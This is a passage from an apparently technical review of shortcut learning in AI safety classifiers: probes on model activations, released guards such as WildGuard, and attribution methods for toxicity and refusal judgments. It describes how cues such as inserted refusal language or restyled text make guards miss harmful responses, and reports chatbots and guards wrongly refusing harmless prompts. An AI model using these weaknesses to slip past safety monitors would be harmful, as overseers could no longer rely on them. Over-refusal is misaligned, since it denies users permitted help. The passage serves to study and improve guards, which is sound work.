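The idea behind retention appears in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), which compares models across different settings and keeps those whose accuracy doesn't change. With high probability the causal model is among them, but other models may be too, because a shortcut that occurs in every dataset is as stable as a cause. If harmful prompts were mostly commands in all 18 datasets, a feature for commands would keep its weight whichever dataset was left out, and its retention would be close to 1.

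Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, makes the same point with invented restaurant reviews in which people tend to praise pizza and criticise sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, although replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change what the reviewer thinks of the food. If half the reviews contain a negation, "delicious" may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, even though replacing it would reverse the meaning of a sentence. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a harmful shortcut requires knowledge of the task as well as statistics.

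An intended feature can have low retention if the probe learns it from only one dataset. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts depended on Mosscap. Some may respond to its fixed system prompt, which is a true shortcut. Others may respond to attempts to extract a password, which a probe should detect but few of the other datasets contain. Both kinds would lose their weight without Mosscap. Retention can also fall when two features carry the same information and the weight moves from one to the other, even if the probe's classifications stay the same.

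Retention also doesn't measure whether a feature is specific to one network. A regularised logistic regression has one best solution, so retraining the probe on the same activations gives the same weights. But the probe's performance can depend heavily on the underlying language model. When InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9 per cent of them and the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none. An auditor would have to repeat the analysis on other networks to find out which low-retention features they share.

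The results also depend on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 features on a Llama model shared only 30 per cent of them when the seed changed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that the features that rarely reappeared in GPT-2 were mostly tied to surface forms such as word fragments and punctuation. Many shortcuts are also tied to surface forms, so another SAE might yield a different list of 14. The shortcuts might still be present, because the unstable features together covered much the same region of activation space each time.

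### Why removing the shortcuts changed so little

When Fomin removed the 14 Llama shortcuts, the mean AUC on the datasets with both classes fell by 0.1 points, from 0.867 to 0.866. One dataset gained 2.8 points and another lost 2.4. Removing the shortcuts should have helped if they caused the failures on unfamiliar data, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap between cross-validation and LODO.

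Fomin's explanation is that other features compensate, just as either cue in the saturated classifier can keep the output at 1 without the other. The SAE has 131,072 features, so removing 14 leaves many possible substitutes.

The design of LODO suggests another reason. The probe tested on Mosscap was not trained on Mosscap, so features that get their weight from that dataset have little weight in this probe. They do have weight in the probes tested on other datasets, but those that are active only on Mosscap prompts contribute nothing to those tests. Such features can raise the cross-validation score without causing any of the errors on unfamiliar data. Those errors may occur because the probe has no feature that detects the new attacks, and removing other features doesn't add one.

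A feature can therefore have a large attribution and low retention without causing the failure. To show that it does cause the failure, an auditor would have to find unfamiliar prompts on which the feature is active and the verdict is wrong, then check that removing the feature corrects the verdict.

### Directions that mark both a dataset and harm

Fomin also considered all the information about dataset identity together. A linear classifier identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6 per cent accuracy using SAE features and 89.1 per cent using raw activations, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. Fomin then removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset and trained the safety probe on what was left.

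Removing the dataset directions lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average, so the dataset directions must have contained something useful for detecting attacks. The effect varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

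A small example shows how removing one signal can damage another. Let harm move the activations along $(1, 0)$, and let a dataset's typical format move them along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Taking out the second direction leaves this much of the harm signal:

$$(1,0) - 0.6\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.64,\,-0.48)$$

Its length is 0.8, so a fifth of the signal is lost. If the two directions had been at right angles, none of it would have been lost.

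Fomin also measured the overlap directly. About 9.2 per cent of the safety probe's weight vector lay within the 16 dataset directions, compared with 0.4 per cent expected by chance (16 directions out of 4,096). This figure is harder to interpret than the loss of accuracy because so many of the datasets contain only one class. Dataset identity therefore predicts the label, and a probe that had learned only shortcuts would also put weight on those directions. The loss of accuracy is better evidence, but Fomin describes even that as consistent with overlap, not as proof that the two signals are causally entangled.

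In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) suggest why such overlap may be unavoidable. They distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary but not sufficient to predict it, such as the word "not". A model needs the word to classify reviews but shouldn't rely on it alone. In their experiments, removing necessary features from a model's internal representation significantly hurt performance. Tool output may be a necessary feature for a probe. It is typical of InjecAgent, but an instruction counts as an injection only if it arrives in data and not from the user, so a probe has to detect the instruction's source. This could explain the 34-point loss.

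Fomin tried seven standard remedies in all, none of which came close to closing the gap.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4, unstable across seeds |
| Remove the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
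| Balance malicious and benign prompts within datasets | 0.0 |
| Remove the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The first two remedies assume that a method can discard dataset identity while keeping the signs of harm, which is difficult if they share directions. The reweighting methods can't break the link between dataset and label for Mosscap, because it contains only attacks, however much each one counts. To break that link, the developer would need benign conversations with the same system prompt. Disappointing results are also common outside AI safety. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight popular methods for coping with unfamiliar data and found that ordinary training did at least as well.

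Changing the probe's input has worked somewhat better. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) appends a short instruction to classify the prompt and reads the activations at its end. On left-out datasets, this raised AUC by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model. Asking for the meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". On Gemma, the instruction seemed to make the signs of attack more similar across datasets, since probes transferred between sources with an AUC of 0.93 instead of 0.74. David and Fomin say the method ranks prompts better, but they don't claim that it closes the gap.

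### Comparing important tokens across datasets

Retention requires a probe with one weight per feature and a new round of training for each dataset. An earlier method works with words and needs only one trained classifier. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, developed it for product and film reviews. It has three steps:

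1. Score every word in a dataset by attribution, average over its occurrences, and lower the scores of rare words. The researchers mainly used BERT's attention weights.
2. Apply the same classifier to a second dataset, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and rank each word $t$ by the difference $\tilde I_t^{A} - \tilde I_t^{B}$.
3. Replace each highly ranked word with synonyms, and keep it on the list only if the classifier's accuracy changes enough.

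The second step relies on the idea that genuine signals such as "great" matter in reviews of anything, while shortcuts such as "Spielberg" matter only in film reviews. But "delicious" matters only in restaurant reviews, even though it is a good sign of a positive opinion. The third step is meant to catch genuine words mistaken for shortcuts, because replacing "delicious" with a synonym should make little difference. By contrast, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the verdict on one kitchen product review from negative to positive.

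Three annotators per word then judged whether the word determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. If it did not, the word counted as a true shortcut. The table shows the share of true shortcuts among the 50 highest-ranked words.

| Dataset | Attribution alone | After comparing datasets | After synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
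| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Attribution alone mostly found words that ought to matter, such as "terrific". Comparing datasets helped a little with film reviews and more with the others, but the synonym swaps made a larger difference for the first two datasets. Using IG instead of attention in the first step gave nearly the same final results, 34 per cent for film reviews and 60 per cent for restaurants.

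The annotators judged whether a word bears on sentiment, not how much the classifier relied on it. Masking the confirmed shortcuts during training, which gives some indication of that reliance, changed accuracy on other kinds of review by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. The words on the list therefore seem to explain little of the classifier's difficulty with new data, as with the features that Fomin removed.

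For a safety classifier, the second dataset would need to contain similar kinds of harm. If one dataset is about fraud and the other about weapons, "phishing" will look specific to the first, just as "delicious" looks specific to restaurants. The synonym test also misses shortcuts based on grammar. If "Write" is replaced with "Compose", the sentence is still a command, so a classifier that flags all commands would give the same output, and the test would wrongly count the verb as a genuine feature.

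Two studies of hate-speech classifiers used comparisons of this kind during training. In *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022) looked for words that had high attributions both in the training data and in errors on a small labelled sample from another dataset. They then penalised the classifier for relying on those words. With IG attributions, the average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes) on other datasets rose from 57.3 to 58.9.

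Their second method, in *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection* (2022), finds the words without labels from the other dataset. A simple classifier learns to tell the two datasets apart, much like Fomin's, and the method penalises only words that both identify the training dataset and have high attributions for the hate-speech verdict. In one dataset these included "football" and "commentary", because many of its sexist posts were about women in sport. With DeepLIFT attributions, average macro-F1 rose from 58.1 to 60.5. Penalising words only because their frequency differed significantly between the datasets gave 57.9, so identifying a dataset was not enough reason to suppress a word.

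## Direct tests of released guard models

Fomin could leave out one dataset after another because a probe trains quickly. An auditor can rarely retrain a released guard model, but can change its inputs and, if the developers published the training data, count the words in that data. Researchers have used these methods to find several shortcuts in released guards without computing a gradient. A working attribution method should find the same shortcuts.

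### Counting words in the training data

The Allen Institute for AI published the data for its guard model WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters. Tasawong and colleagues searched these data for words that tend to occur with one label, using local mutual information (LMI):

$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p(w,y)$ is the share of all words in the data that are $w$ in a prompt with label $y$, $p(y\mid w)$ is the share of the word's occurrences that have this label, and $p(y)$ is the label's overall share. The logarithm is positive if the word occurs with the label more often than average, and the factor $p(w,y)$ gives more weight to common words. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) used LMI to find giveaway phrases in a fact-checking dataset, rather than $p(y\mid w)$ alone, because $p(y\mid w)$ favours rare phrases.

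Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose half the words in a dataset come from harmful prompts.

| Word | Share of all words | Share of its uses in harmful prompts | LMI with "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| write | 2% | 90% | 0.0106 |
| the | 5% | 55% | 0.0026 |
| ransomware | 0.001% | 100% | 0.000007 |

"Ransomware" has the lowest LMI even though it predicts the label perfectly, because it appears in hardly any prompts. "The" is a poor predictor, but its LMI is almost 400 times as high. The real list of harm-associated words for WildGuard is similarly mixed, with "Write", "Generate" and "Create" alongside "the", "of" and "a".

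The five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". WildGuard's data therefore have much the same flaw as the invented guard's data in the first section. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to synthetic data, which often follow consistent patterns.

### Lists of words that ask for nothing

Word counts show which associations a guard could have learned. To test whether the guard had learned them, Tasawong and colleagues prompted it with lists of 1 to 100 words, drawn at random from the 100 words most associated with harm. They did the same with NemoGuard, an NVIDIA guard, using words from its own training data. They counted the lists as safe because a list such as "controversial target from against" makes no request. Both guards generally rejected longer lists more often, and they rejected these lists more often than lists of random words from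 the model's vocabulary.

The random words don't closely match the others, because words like "controversial" and "against" hint at conflict and most random words don't. A guard that wrongly treats "Write" as a sign of harm could produce this result, but so could one that reacts to an accumulation of hostile words. Feng and colleagues similarly object that piling up such words may change a prompt's meaning or add real evidence of harm. Lists made only of command verbs and words like "the" would be a better test, because those words have no bearing on harm.

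Tasawong and colleagues also found that words associated with safe prompts made the guards miss more of the harmful prompts. The effect on WildGuard was small. It missed at most 20 of 683 harmful prompts, compared with 135 for NemoGuard.

WildGuard's results on public benchmarks partly fit the idea that it relies on keywords. In its training data, 33 per cent of the words in an average safe prompt were safe-associated and 16.5 per cent were harm-associated. The safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark have similar proportions (29 and 13 per cent), and 98.4 per cent of the XSTest prompts that WildGuard flagged were harmful. The safe prompts in OR-Bench have the opposite pattern (15 and 30 per cent), and only 39.9 per cent of the prompts it flagged there were harmful. However, the benchmarks differ in other ways, including how many of their prompts are harmful and how hard the safe ones are.

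XSTest also provides evidence that WildGuard does not rely on keywords alone. The benchmark's harmful prompts contain more safe-associated words than its safe ones (36 per cent) and about as many harm-associated words (13.5 per cent). A guard that weighed only these keywords could not tell the two groups apart, yet WildGuard caught 91.5 per cent of the harmful prompts with very few false alarms.

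### Subtracting the score of a shuffled prompt

If a guard relies on keywords, it should give a prompt much the same score after someone shuffles the words, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary. Tasawong and colleagues used this to correct WildGuard without retraining it:

$$f_{\text{corrected}}(x) = f(x) - \alpha\,\lambda\, f(\text{shuffled } x)$$

Here $f$ is the guard's logit, $\lambda$ is a weight based on the proportion of keywords in the prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Harm-associated and safe-associated words get separate corrections. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. Recall is the percentage of harmful prompts that the guard flags, and precision is the percentage of flagged prompts that are harmful.

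| Correction | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| Harm-associated words, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 90.9 | 72.7 | 80.8 |
| Harm-associated words, $\alpha = 1$ | 86.3 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Safe-associated words, $\alpha = 1$ | 95.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |

On average, the full-strength correction for harm-associated words raises precision by 5.8 points and lowers recall by 7.3 points. If these averages applied to a test set with 1,000 harmful prompts, the guard would raise about 129 fewer false alarms but miss 73 more harmful prompts.

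The trade-off arises because a shortcut often gives the right answer. Suppose WildGuard flags any prompt with a positive logit, and the correction subtracts 1.2 from the logits of three commands. A request for a birthday poem falls from 1.0 to −0.2, so the guard now correctly accepts it. A blatantly harmful request falls from 4.0 to 2.8 and is still flagged. A subtly harmful request falls from 1.1 to −0.1, and the guard misses it, because it had relied on keywords to compensate for poor detection of the user's intent. Tasawong and colleagues recommend dealing with shortcuts during training because the correction removes the keywords' contribution without improving how well the guard detects intent.

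Shuffling also leaves words like "bomb" in the prompt, so the correction subtracts some legitimate evidence along with the shortcut. Raising the threshold would usually increase precision and lower recall too, so that trade-off alone doesn't prove the correction isolates a shortcut.

### Alarming words in harmless prompts

Editing a realistic prompt gives a more natural test than a word list. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five released prompt-injection guards on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, then tested them again with those words removed. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts each guard rejected.

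| Guard | Ordinary harmless prompts | Prompts with attack words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

In the first two columns, LakeraGuard's false alarm rate is 49 points higher with attack words than without them, but those columns come from different prompts. When the prompts are otherwise unchanged, removing the words lowers the rate by only 11 points, so most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps the topic or the remaining phrasing. For ProtectAIv2, the words account for 30 points of the 40-point gap. Li and colleagues describe the larger gaps as the effect of inserting a trigger word, but the last column doesn't support that description for LakeraGuard or Deepset.

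Another useful control in their design is to insert a neutral technical term of similar length instead of the attack word. *Style Over Substance* (2026), a study of language models as safety judges, adds two more controls. It counts a changed verdict only if the original verdict was correct, so every counted change is a new error. It also has the judge score the unchanged text three times, and treats an effect as real only if it exceeds the variation across those three runs.

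In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report that WildGuard accepted only 77 per cent of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Llama Guard 3 accepted 95 per cent, though it did worse than WildGuard overall on benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless texts. They also revealed prompts to the guards a tenth at a time and recorded the score at each step. The scores of WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from low to almost certain when a single fragment appeared.

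Revealing a prompt in steps requires no prior guess about the cue and takes about ten forward passes. A jump in the score isn't necessarily a mistake, because a partial prompt such as "How do I kill" doesn't yet include "a mosquito". A score that stays high on the full prompt is stronger evidence of a shortcut.

### Refusals and the label "unharmful"

Some guards also classify a chatbot's responses, and Feng and colleagues found a more extreme imbalance in the data for this task. They counted the labels of 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, WildGuard's training set.

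| Response | Labelled harmful | Labelled unharmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 | 10,651 |
| Complies | 8,341 | 2,294 |

A rule that labels every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful would get 89 per cent of these labels right, regardless of what the response says about the subject. GR-Train, the training set for the GuardReasoner guards, is nearly as one-sided: only 114 of its 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. The imbalance probably arises because developers often collect harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful responses from models without it. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also predicts that typical refusal language correlates strongly with safety.

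Refusal language is a more sensible cue than grammar, because refusing usually makes a response harmless. It is still a shortcut, since a response can contain both refusal language and harmful content, and a guard should judge the content. Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six families and found that refusal language can mislead guards trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train, while neutral sentences had much less effect. Two guards trained on data from Aegis2, a more varied dataset, were much less affected, and refusal language misled them little more than neutral sentences did. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers haven't disclosed the mix of their training data, also showed the shortcut.

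This pattern suggests a shared shortcut. A habit that came from one network's random seed would be unlikely to appear in all three guards trained on the skewed data and hardly at all in the two trained on the varied data. The three also work differently, since WildGuard gives its verdict directly and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning first. But five guards are a small sample, and they aren't fully independent, since GuardReasoner's training data include material from WildGuardMix (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*). The groups may also differ in their base models and training methods. Training one base model on each dataset with several seeds would separate these influences.

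It is also unclear why the Aegis2 data help. The dataset's developers added 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which offer an alternative, explain the danger or redirect the conversation. These responses add no harmful refusals, so a refusal could still perfectly predict the "unharmful" label. One possible explanation is that a guard can no longer recognise most harmless responses by their refusal language and has to learn other signs of safety. If so, an audit that only measured how often refusals are harmful would miss what makes the dataset better.

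Feng and colleagues compared a small and a large guard in each of three families. The smaller one was more affected in 16 of 18 comparisons. The two GuardReasoner models learned from the same data, so the data can't explain the difference between them. The shortcut seems to come from the data, and the network's size affects how heavily the guard relies on it. Small networks may be worse at judging the content and so give more weight to an easy cue. Each guard is a single trained network, so the comparison doesn't show how much reliance varies between seeds.

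### Masking a few heads and neurons

Feng and colleagues repaired seven of the guards without changing their remaining weights. For each guard, they learned a mask that divides the attention heads and MLP neurons into a part to keep and a part to remove. They chose the mask by minimising a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}(\text{kept}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{misled}}(\text{removed}) + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}}$$

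The first term is small if the guard still gives its normal outputs when it uses only the kept part. The second is small if the guard gives its misled outputs when it uses the removed part instead. The third penalises removing many components. The examples included ordinary refusals and compliant responses so that the mask would not destroy the guard's ability to recognise a refusal. After training, the researchers permanently switched off the removed part, which made up 0.7 to 8.6 per cent of the components.

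The repair reduced the failures caused by refusal language by about 79 per cent on average on WildGuard's test set and 80 per cent on the Aegis2 test set. Five of the guards also report whether a response is a refusal, and their F1 scores on this task changed by at most 2.1 points on ordinary responses. This suggests that the shortcut and the recognition of refusals do not depend on exactly the same components, because removing the shortcut should otherwise have damaged that recognition too.

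The guards' behaviour before the repair also suggests that the two are partly separable. When refusal language changed a guard's verdict on harm, its refusal label also changed in only 19 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the guard. The separation isn't complete, though, as WildGuard recognised 98 per cent of real refusals before the repair and 93 per cent after it. Masking only neurons removed nearly all of WildGuard's shortcut but lowered its F1 score for harm from 75.9 to 41.6, while masking only attention heads left more than 40 per cent of the effect in place.

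Part of the improvement may come from the repaired guards answering "harmful" more readily. On WildGuard's test set, they caught more harmful responses on average (77 per cent, up from 72), but their F1 score hardly changed, which implies that precision fell by roughly six points. A guard that answers "harmful" more readily is harder to mislead with any cue, whether or not the repair removed the right components. Comparing the repaired guards with the original guard at a lower threshold would show how much of the gain comes from this shift. The test of the repair also used the same refusal expressions as the training of the mask, so it doesn't show how well the repair works for other expressions.

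### Attribution on the same guards

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply gradient attribution to the guards in which Tasawong and colleagues or Feng and colleagues found these shortcuts, though some studies come close.

Lek and colleagues computed attention scores for several released guards and compared them with a masking method for their own guard, LLaDA-Guard. They replaced the highest-scoring words in unsafe prompts until Qwen3Guard judged the result safe. The masking method needed fewer replacements than attention. Because Qwen3Guard was always the judge, the test measures whether a method finds words that affect Qwen3Guard's verdict. A correct attribution for WildGuard could therefore do badly if WildGuard relied on different words.

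Islam and Surdeanu applied LIME and SHAP to small classifiers trained on WildGuardMix and scored the results against words that GPT-4o-mini had picked out as reasons for the label. LIME reached an F1 score of at most 33 and SHAP at most 40, while Islam and Surdeanu's own classifier, trained to predict such words, reached 76. These scores don't measure whether LIME and SHAP are faithful, because a faithful method would score lower for highlighting a shortcut, such as "Write", that the classifier relied on.

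An older study, *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021), compared LMI directly with integrated gradients (IG). Du and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In 25.3 per cent of training examples, the word with the highest IG score was among the 5 per cent of words with the highest LMI. For a fact-checking dataset, the figure was 10.8 per cent. They conclude that the models rely heavily on such words. But high-LMI words are mostly common ones like "not" and "is", which may make up far more than 5 per cent of an ordinary sentence. If they made up a third of each sentence, picking words at random would give a figure of 33 per cent. Du and colleagues also computed IG from BERT's output vectors, where each position already contains information from the rest of the text.

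An auditor's choice of weighting can hide these shortcuts. For example, dividing IG scores by word frequency, as Pu and colleagues did, would lower the rank of "What" and "How" in WildGuard's list, even though they are among the strongest cues in its training data.

Attributions can be graded against the effects of changing the input, provided both measure the same effect. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* defined the evidence for an unsafe reply by deleting earlier text and generating the reply again. Gradient times input did no better than IG at finding this evidence (an AUROC of 51.7 per cent), while a probe built for the task reached 94.4 per cent. The paper explains that gradients and deletion can give different results when an effect is saturated or spread over a passage. The gradients also explained the likelihood of one fixed reply, whereas the deletion test let the model write a new one.

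Changing the input takes less compute than attribution for checking a few suspected cues, but more for a broad search. On 300 prompts, IG with 50 steps takes 15,000 forward and backward passes. Testing one cue by changing the input takes 600 forward passes, and testing the top 100 words on an LMI list takes 30,300.

To test a guard model by changing its inputs, an auditor first has to guess the cue. Word counts from the training data can suggest cues, but only if the data is published and the cues consist of words. Attribution requires neither the training data nor a prior guess, though the auditor still has to recognise the pattern in the highlighted words.

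Changing the input works better than attribution for finding cues that aren't tied to particular words. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) had a language model rewrite responses in other styles, which hardly affected how a human annotator labelled them. One style raised WildGuard's false negative rate on harmful responses by 12 percentage points and ShieldGemma's by 20. An attribution for the rewritten text would spread this effect over many words.

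Feng and colleagues' repair of WildGuard offers a good way to test attribution on a real guard. The original and repaired versions have the same training and most of the same components, but the original relies much more on refusal language. A researcher could compute attributions for both on the same responses. The scores for refusal language should fall after the repair, though not to zero, because the repaired guard still uses refusals as legitimate evidence. If the scores stayed the same while the effect of changing the input mostly disappeared, the attribution to refusal language would be an artefact.

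## Attribution applied to toxicity classifiers and language-model safety judgments

The best-known shortcut in toxicity classifiers is relying on identity words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "black". Abusive comments often contain these words, so they predict the toxic label in the training data, and classifiers learned to flag harmless comments that contain them. Researchers already knew about this shortcut when they began to study it with attribution, and they used attribution scores mainly to measure it and to train classifiers not to rely on it.

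### Penalties on identity words

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a small convolutional network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. Integrated gradients (IG) attributed most of the first score to "gay". The lower score for "I am straight" confirms this, since only that word differs.

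They then retrained the network with a penalty on the attribution of identity words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\sum_{i\in I} a_i^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the usual training loss, $a_i$ is the IG score of token $i$ for the toxic class, $I$ is the set of tokens on a hand-written list of identity words, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares training with this penalty to ordinary training and to a cruder method that replaces every identity word with the same special token. The figures are means of five runs, and the error rates are shares of all test comments that contain identity words.

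| Measure | Ordinary training | IG penalty | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, comments with identity words | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| False negatives, same comments | 5.7% | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| F1, all comments | 0.728 | 0.752 | 0.607 |
| False-positive gap, templates | 2.77 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| False-negative gap, templates | 3.51 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The last two rows come from artificial sentences such as "Being gay is wonderful" and "I hate lesbian", which Liu and Avci made by putting different identity words into the same templates. The gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity word's error rate and the overall rate.

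The mean attribution of "gay" fell from 0.272 to zero, but that alone proves little because training penalised this attribution directly. A feature can also matter even when its IG score is zero, as the function $x^2-x$ showed. The templates are better evidence because they test the classifier's decisions. On real comments, however, the penalty lowered false positives by only 0.3 points, which may be within the variation between runs. Templates contain few other words, so they probably exaggerate how often an identity word determines the decision. Liu and Avci also acknowledge that their classifier ignores an identity word even when someone uses it as an insult.

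*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) penalises an attribution score based on removing words instead of on gradients. The method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), masks a word and records the change in the hate score, repeats this while a language model varies the neighbouring words, and averages the changes. This average measures what the word contributes regardless of its neighbours, so a penalised network can still learn that "black" is hateful in certain combinations.

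The researchers fine-tuned BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and separately on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They then tested the models on New York Times articles that contain identity words, and counted every flagged article as a false alarm. The figures are means of ten runs.

| Training | False alarms, Gab | F1, Gab | False alarms, Stormfront | F1, Stormfront |
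|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2% | 67.9 | 7.7% | 55.4 |
| Identity words deleted | 10.2% | 63.4 | 7.5% | 54.6 |
| Weak SOC penalty | 16.8% | 69.5 | 6.1% | 55.6 |
| Strong SOC penalty | 9.9% | 66.7 | 4.6% | 55.0 |

For Gab, the strong penalty removed about as many false alarms as deleting the words, but it cost less accuracy on the original task.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, retrained the networks, with mixed results. On Gab, the weak penalty reduced false alarms from 29.5 to 25.4 per cent, a slightly smaller improvement than in the original study. On Stormfront, the strong penalty raised false alarms from 8.1 to 9.1 per cent. Individual runs varied by more than this increase, so the benefit on Stormfront is uncertain. A simpler penalty, which masks the word without varying its neighbours, reduced false alarms on Gab to 9.8 per cent, though F1 fell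 from 60.1 to 56.5.

SOC also ranked words that nobody had listed in advance. Before the penalty, the 20 highest-ranked words in the Gab test set included "nitrous" and "nihon". Both begin with the same letters as a racial slur, and BERT splits uncommon words into pieces, so the network may have reacted to the spelling. If so, SOC found a new shortcut, which a few edited sentences could confirm. But a rare word can also reach the top of the list because of one unusual post, and Kennedy and colleagues didn't test these words separately.

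### Comparing attribution with word swaps

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, checked attributions for identity words on a much larger scale. They tested 16 variants of attribution on BERT, RoBERTa and three language models prompted to judge whether a comment was hate speech. For each comment, they replaced the identity word with words for other groups, measured how much the probability of the original verdict changed, and correlated this change with the identity word's attribution. They excluded slurs because these can be legitimate evidence of toxicity.

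Occlusion and several L2 scores, including the plain gradient norm, were generally best at finding verdicts that depended on the group. Averaging a gradient's components did considerably worse than taking their norm, as Bastings and colleagues had found with planted cues. Across 4,000 verdicts by the language model Qwen3-4B, swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with the higher gradient norms and 0.09 points in the other half.

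This is strong evidence that the scores are useful, but part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. If the gradients are of the probability, they are larger for every token when the model is uncertain, and any change of wording also tends to have a larger effect. Comparing the identity word's score with those of other words in the same comment would show how much of the result is specific to identity.

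Attribution scores were less reliable for choosing between classifiers. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of BERT, trained with and without remedies for bias, and four prompts for each language model. Average attribution on identity words didn't consistently rank these variants by how much their predictions changed in the swap test. Running the swap test on a separate validation set ranked them better, perfectly so for the language models, and often takes less compute than attribution. A lower average score for a cue is therefore not enough to conclude that one guard relies on it less than another.

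Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers with attribution penalties, which consistently narrowed the differences in false-negative rates between groups. But after training with a gradient-based penalty, IG became worse at detecting the bias that remained, while occlusion and most L2 scores could still detect it. A developer who uses a penalty like Liu and Avci's should therefore audit the resulting classifier with another method.

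### Words that trigger refusals

A chatbot makes a safety judgment of its own when it refuses a request. If it refuses "How can I kill time on a long flight?", it has probably reacted to "kill" instead of the intent. In their search for such words, Pu and colleagues divided the IG scores from their imitating classifiers by each token's frequency in English:

$$\text{AdjIG}_i = \frac{\text{IG}_i}{\text{freq}(x_i)^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta = 1$$

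The adjustment is meant to remove words like "the", but it can also remove a shortcut made of common words. Suppose "how" is one in 500 words of English and has an IG score of 0.3, while "sneak" is one in 500,000 and has a score of 0.01. The adjusted scores are 150 and 5,000, so "sneak" ranks far above "how". With $\beta = 0.5$ the two would be nearly equal, at 6.7 and 7.1.

The adjustment can also favour word fragments. "Ians" ranked highly for the Qwen and Gemma models, perhaps because it rarely appears as a word by itself, so its score was divided by a very small number.

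Pu and colleagues turned the words into a test by having GPT-4o-mini write new harmless prompts around the three highest-scoring tokens of an earlier prompt. They kept a new prompt only if the imitating classifier rejected it, and then measured how often the real model refused. The resulting dataset has 450,000 prompts, including a harder set of 30,000 that at least five models had rejected. Gemma models refused most often, and the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters refused least often.

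These refusals confirm that the prompts are difficult, but not that the three tokens are the cause. The earlier prompt could itself be harmful, and the new one may have kept its topic or phrasing. The filter also selected any prompt the imitating classifier flagged, whatever the reason. A control set built around equally rare tokens with low IG scores would separate these influences.

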